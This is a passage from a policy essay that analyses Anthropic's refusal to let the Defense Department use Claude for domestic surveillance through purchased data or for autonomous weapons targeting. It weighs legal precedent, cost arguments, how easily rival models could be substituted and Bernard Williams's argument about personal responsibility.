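The surveillance restriction was more likely to matter, because the Department had already done a small-scale version of what Anthropic wanted to rule out. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get long-term records of a phone's location from a phone company. The Department's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2021 that it did not think this ruling covered data it bought commercially. It also said its staff had received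 permission to search Americans' location data five times in the previous two and a half years.

In letters that Wyden released in January 2024, the National Security Agency acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet traffic, though not the content of their messages. The Defense Department wrote that it knew of no law requiring a court order for information that companies and foreign governments can also buy. But internal rules approved by the attorney general limit how military intelligence agencies collect, keep and search information about Americans. The low number of searches, five in two and a half years, suggests that such rules can work, at least when each search needs separate approval.

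The law in this area was written when analysis was expensive. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to turn purchased records into a profile of one person. A thousand analysts each working 2,000 hours a year could profile a million people a year, and would need 340 years to profile all 340 million Americans. If a model could produce each profile for ten cents, profiling everyone would cost $34 million. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Anthropic thought AI changed what the existing rules permit.

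They also show why one developer's restriction would have had little effect. If Claude were unavailable and the next best model cost three times as much, the bill would rise to about $100 million, which the Department could easily afford. A substitute might be harder to find now that OpenAI says its contract prohibits deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. But Google's reported terms on surveillance are much less strict, xAI has no known limits beyond the law, and the Department could run an open-weight model itself.

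The Department has said publicly that it did not want to do this. But its talks with Anthropic finally broke down over commercial bulk data, and officials seldom fight so hard for an option they are sure they will never use. The chance that this restriction would have prevented anything is probably small, but higher than for the weapons restriction.

### Since the switch

As of early December, there seems to be no public evidence that the Department has begun either use since it replaced Claude. If it had been eager to begin and Anthropic had been stopping it, there might be some sign by now, since other models have been available for classified work for months.

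This is still weak evidence. Both uses would probably be secret, and earlier purchases of Americans' data became public only after a senator had pressed for years. The Department could also start gradually, with searches that it describes as aimed at foreigners. Congress does at least require annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Department approves and deploys, and notice of any change to Directive 3000.09. There seems to be no similar reporting requirement for the use of language models on purchased data.

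### Delay, publicity and Congress

A restriction that fails to prevent a use may still delay it. Until early 2026 Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, so anyone there who wanted a language model for a forbidden purpose would have had to wait for a rival's. The wait was at most about two years, and no one has shown that anybody was waiting. A delay is more useful if someone makes a rule in that time. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reported that some lawmakers wanted Congress to set rules for the Department's use of AI, autonomous weapons or both. Congress does not appear to have enacted either of Anthropic's restrictions since.

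Publicity about the dispute probably did more than Anthropic's restriction itself. OpenAI announced its March 2 promise on purchased data only after critics had spent a weekend comparing its terms with what Anthropic had refused. It very likely would not have done so if Anthropic had quietly signed in February. The promise has loopholes, but it covers a model the Department uses, and Anthropic's restriction no longer does. The dispute also led the Department to say publicly that it intended neither of the uses Anthropic had restricted, and officials who later changed their minds would have to explain why.

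The punishment of Anthropic, by contrast, worked against such limits. Judge Henderson warned in her dissent, which Bot Mutiny quotes, that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. A developer that might have asked for a limit in private may now decide not to. The Department also lost a supplier whose model was trained to refuse some requests, and it signed up others on looser terms. On balance, the dispute may have slightly improved protection against surveillance through OpenAI's added wording, but a similar gain on weapons is hard to identify.

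### "Someone else will supply it"

For the uses that the two restrictions cover, it is close to true that the Department can get what it wants from another company. But saying that Anthropic achieved nothing by refusing except to lose a customer would overstate how easy substitution is, since a substitute can arrive late, cost more or work less well.

The argument that refusal is pointless is also partly self-fulfilling. If Google signs because it expects OpenAI to supply the Pentagon anyway, and OpenAI signs because it expects the same of Google, both predictions are correct, but they don't show that refusing together would have failed. In the assurance game described earlier, a seller would have held firm if it was more than two thirds sure its rival would too. Companies are less likely to reach that level of confidence if they keep telling each other that refusal is pointless.

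A different reply is that a company is responsible for what it does, whatever others do. In a well-known example from 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he turns it down, it will go to someone who will do it with more enthusiasm. If only the consequences count, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning left out the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions. Amodei's statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms belongs to this tradition.

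Critics say that this puts one's own integrity ahead of the people who are harmed. If George's replacement builds worse weapons faster, George's integrity does nothing for the victims. Similarly, if a rival's model analyzes an American's movements, that person is no better off because Claude didn't do it. The objection has force when staying involved would reduce the harm. But Anthropic was asked to give up the two restrictions, not offered a chance to stay and supervise, and it could not see how the Department used Claude. It is therefore unclear what good it could have done by staying on those terms.

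If Anthropic sincerely thinks Claude can't reliably choose targets, it has an ordinary reason not to sell Claude for that purpose, even if rivals would sell their own models. In the same way, an engineer who believes a bridge will collapse shouldn't certify it just because another engineer would.

Anyone who accepts this reply has to apply it to permitted uses as well. If Anthropic is responsible for its own part, it is responsible for what Claude contributed to the raid in Venezuela and the war in Iran, just as it would have been for the two uses it refused. Using Claude in the Minab strike would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, so the contract would have allowed it, but Anthropic might still share responsibility for the deaths if Claude helped to pick the target. Amodei said the company didn't know whether Claude had been involved.
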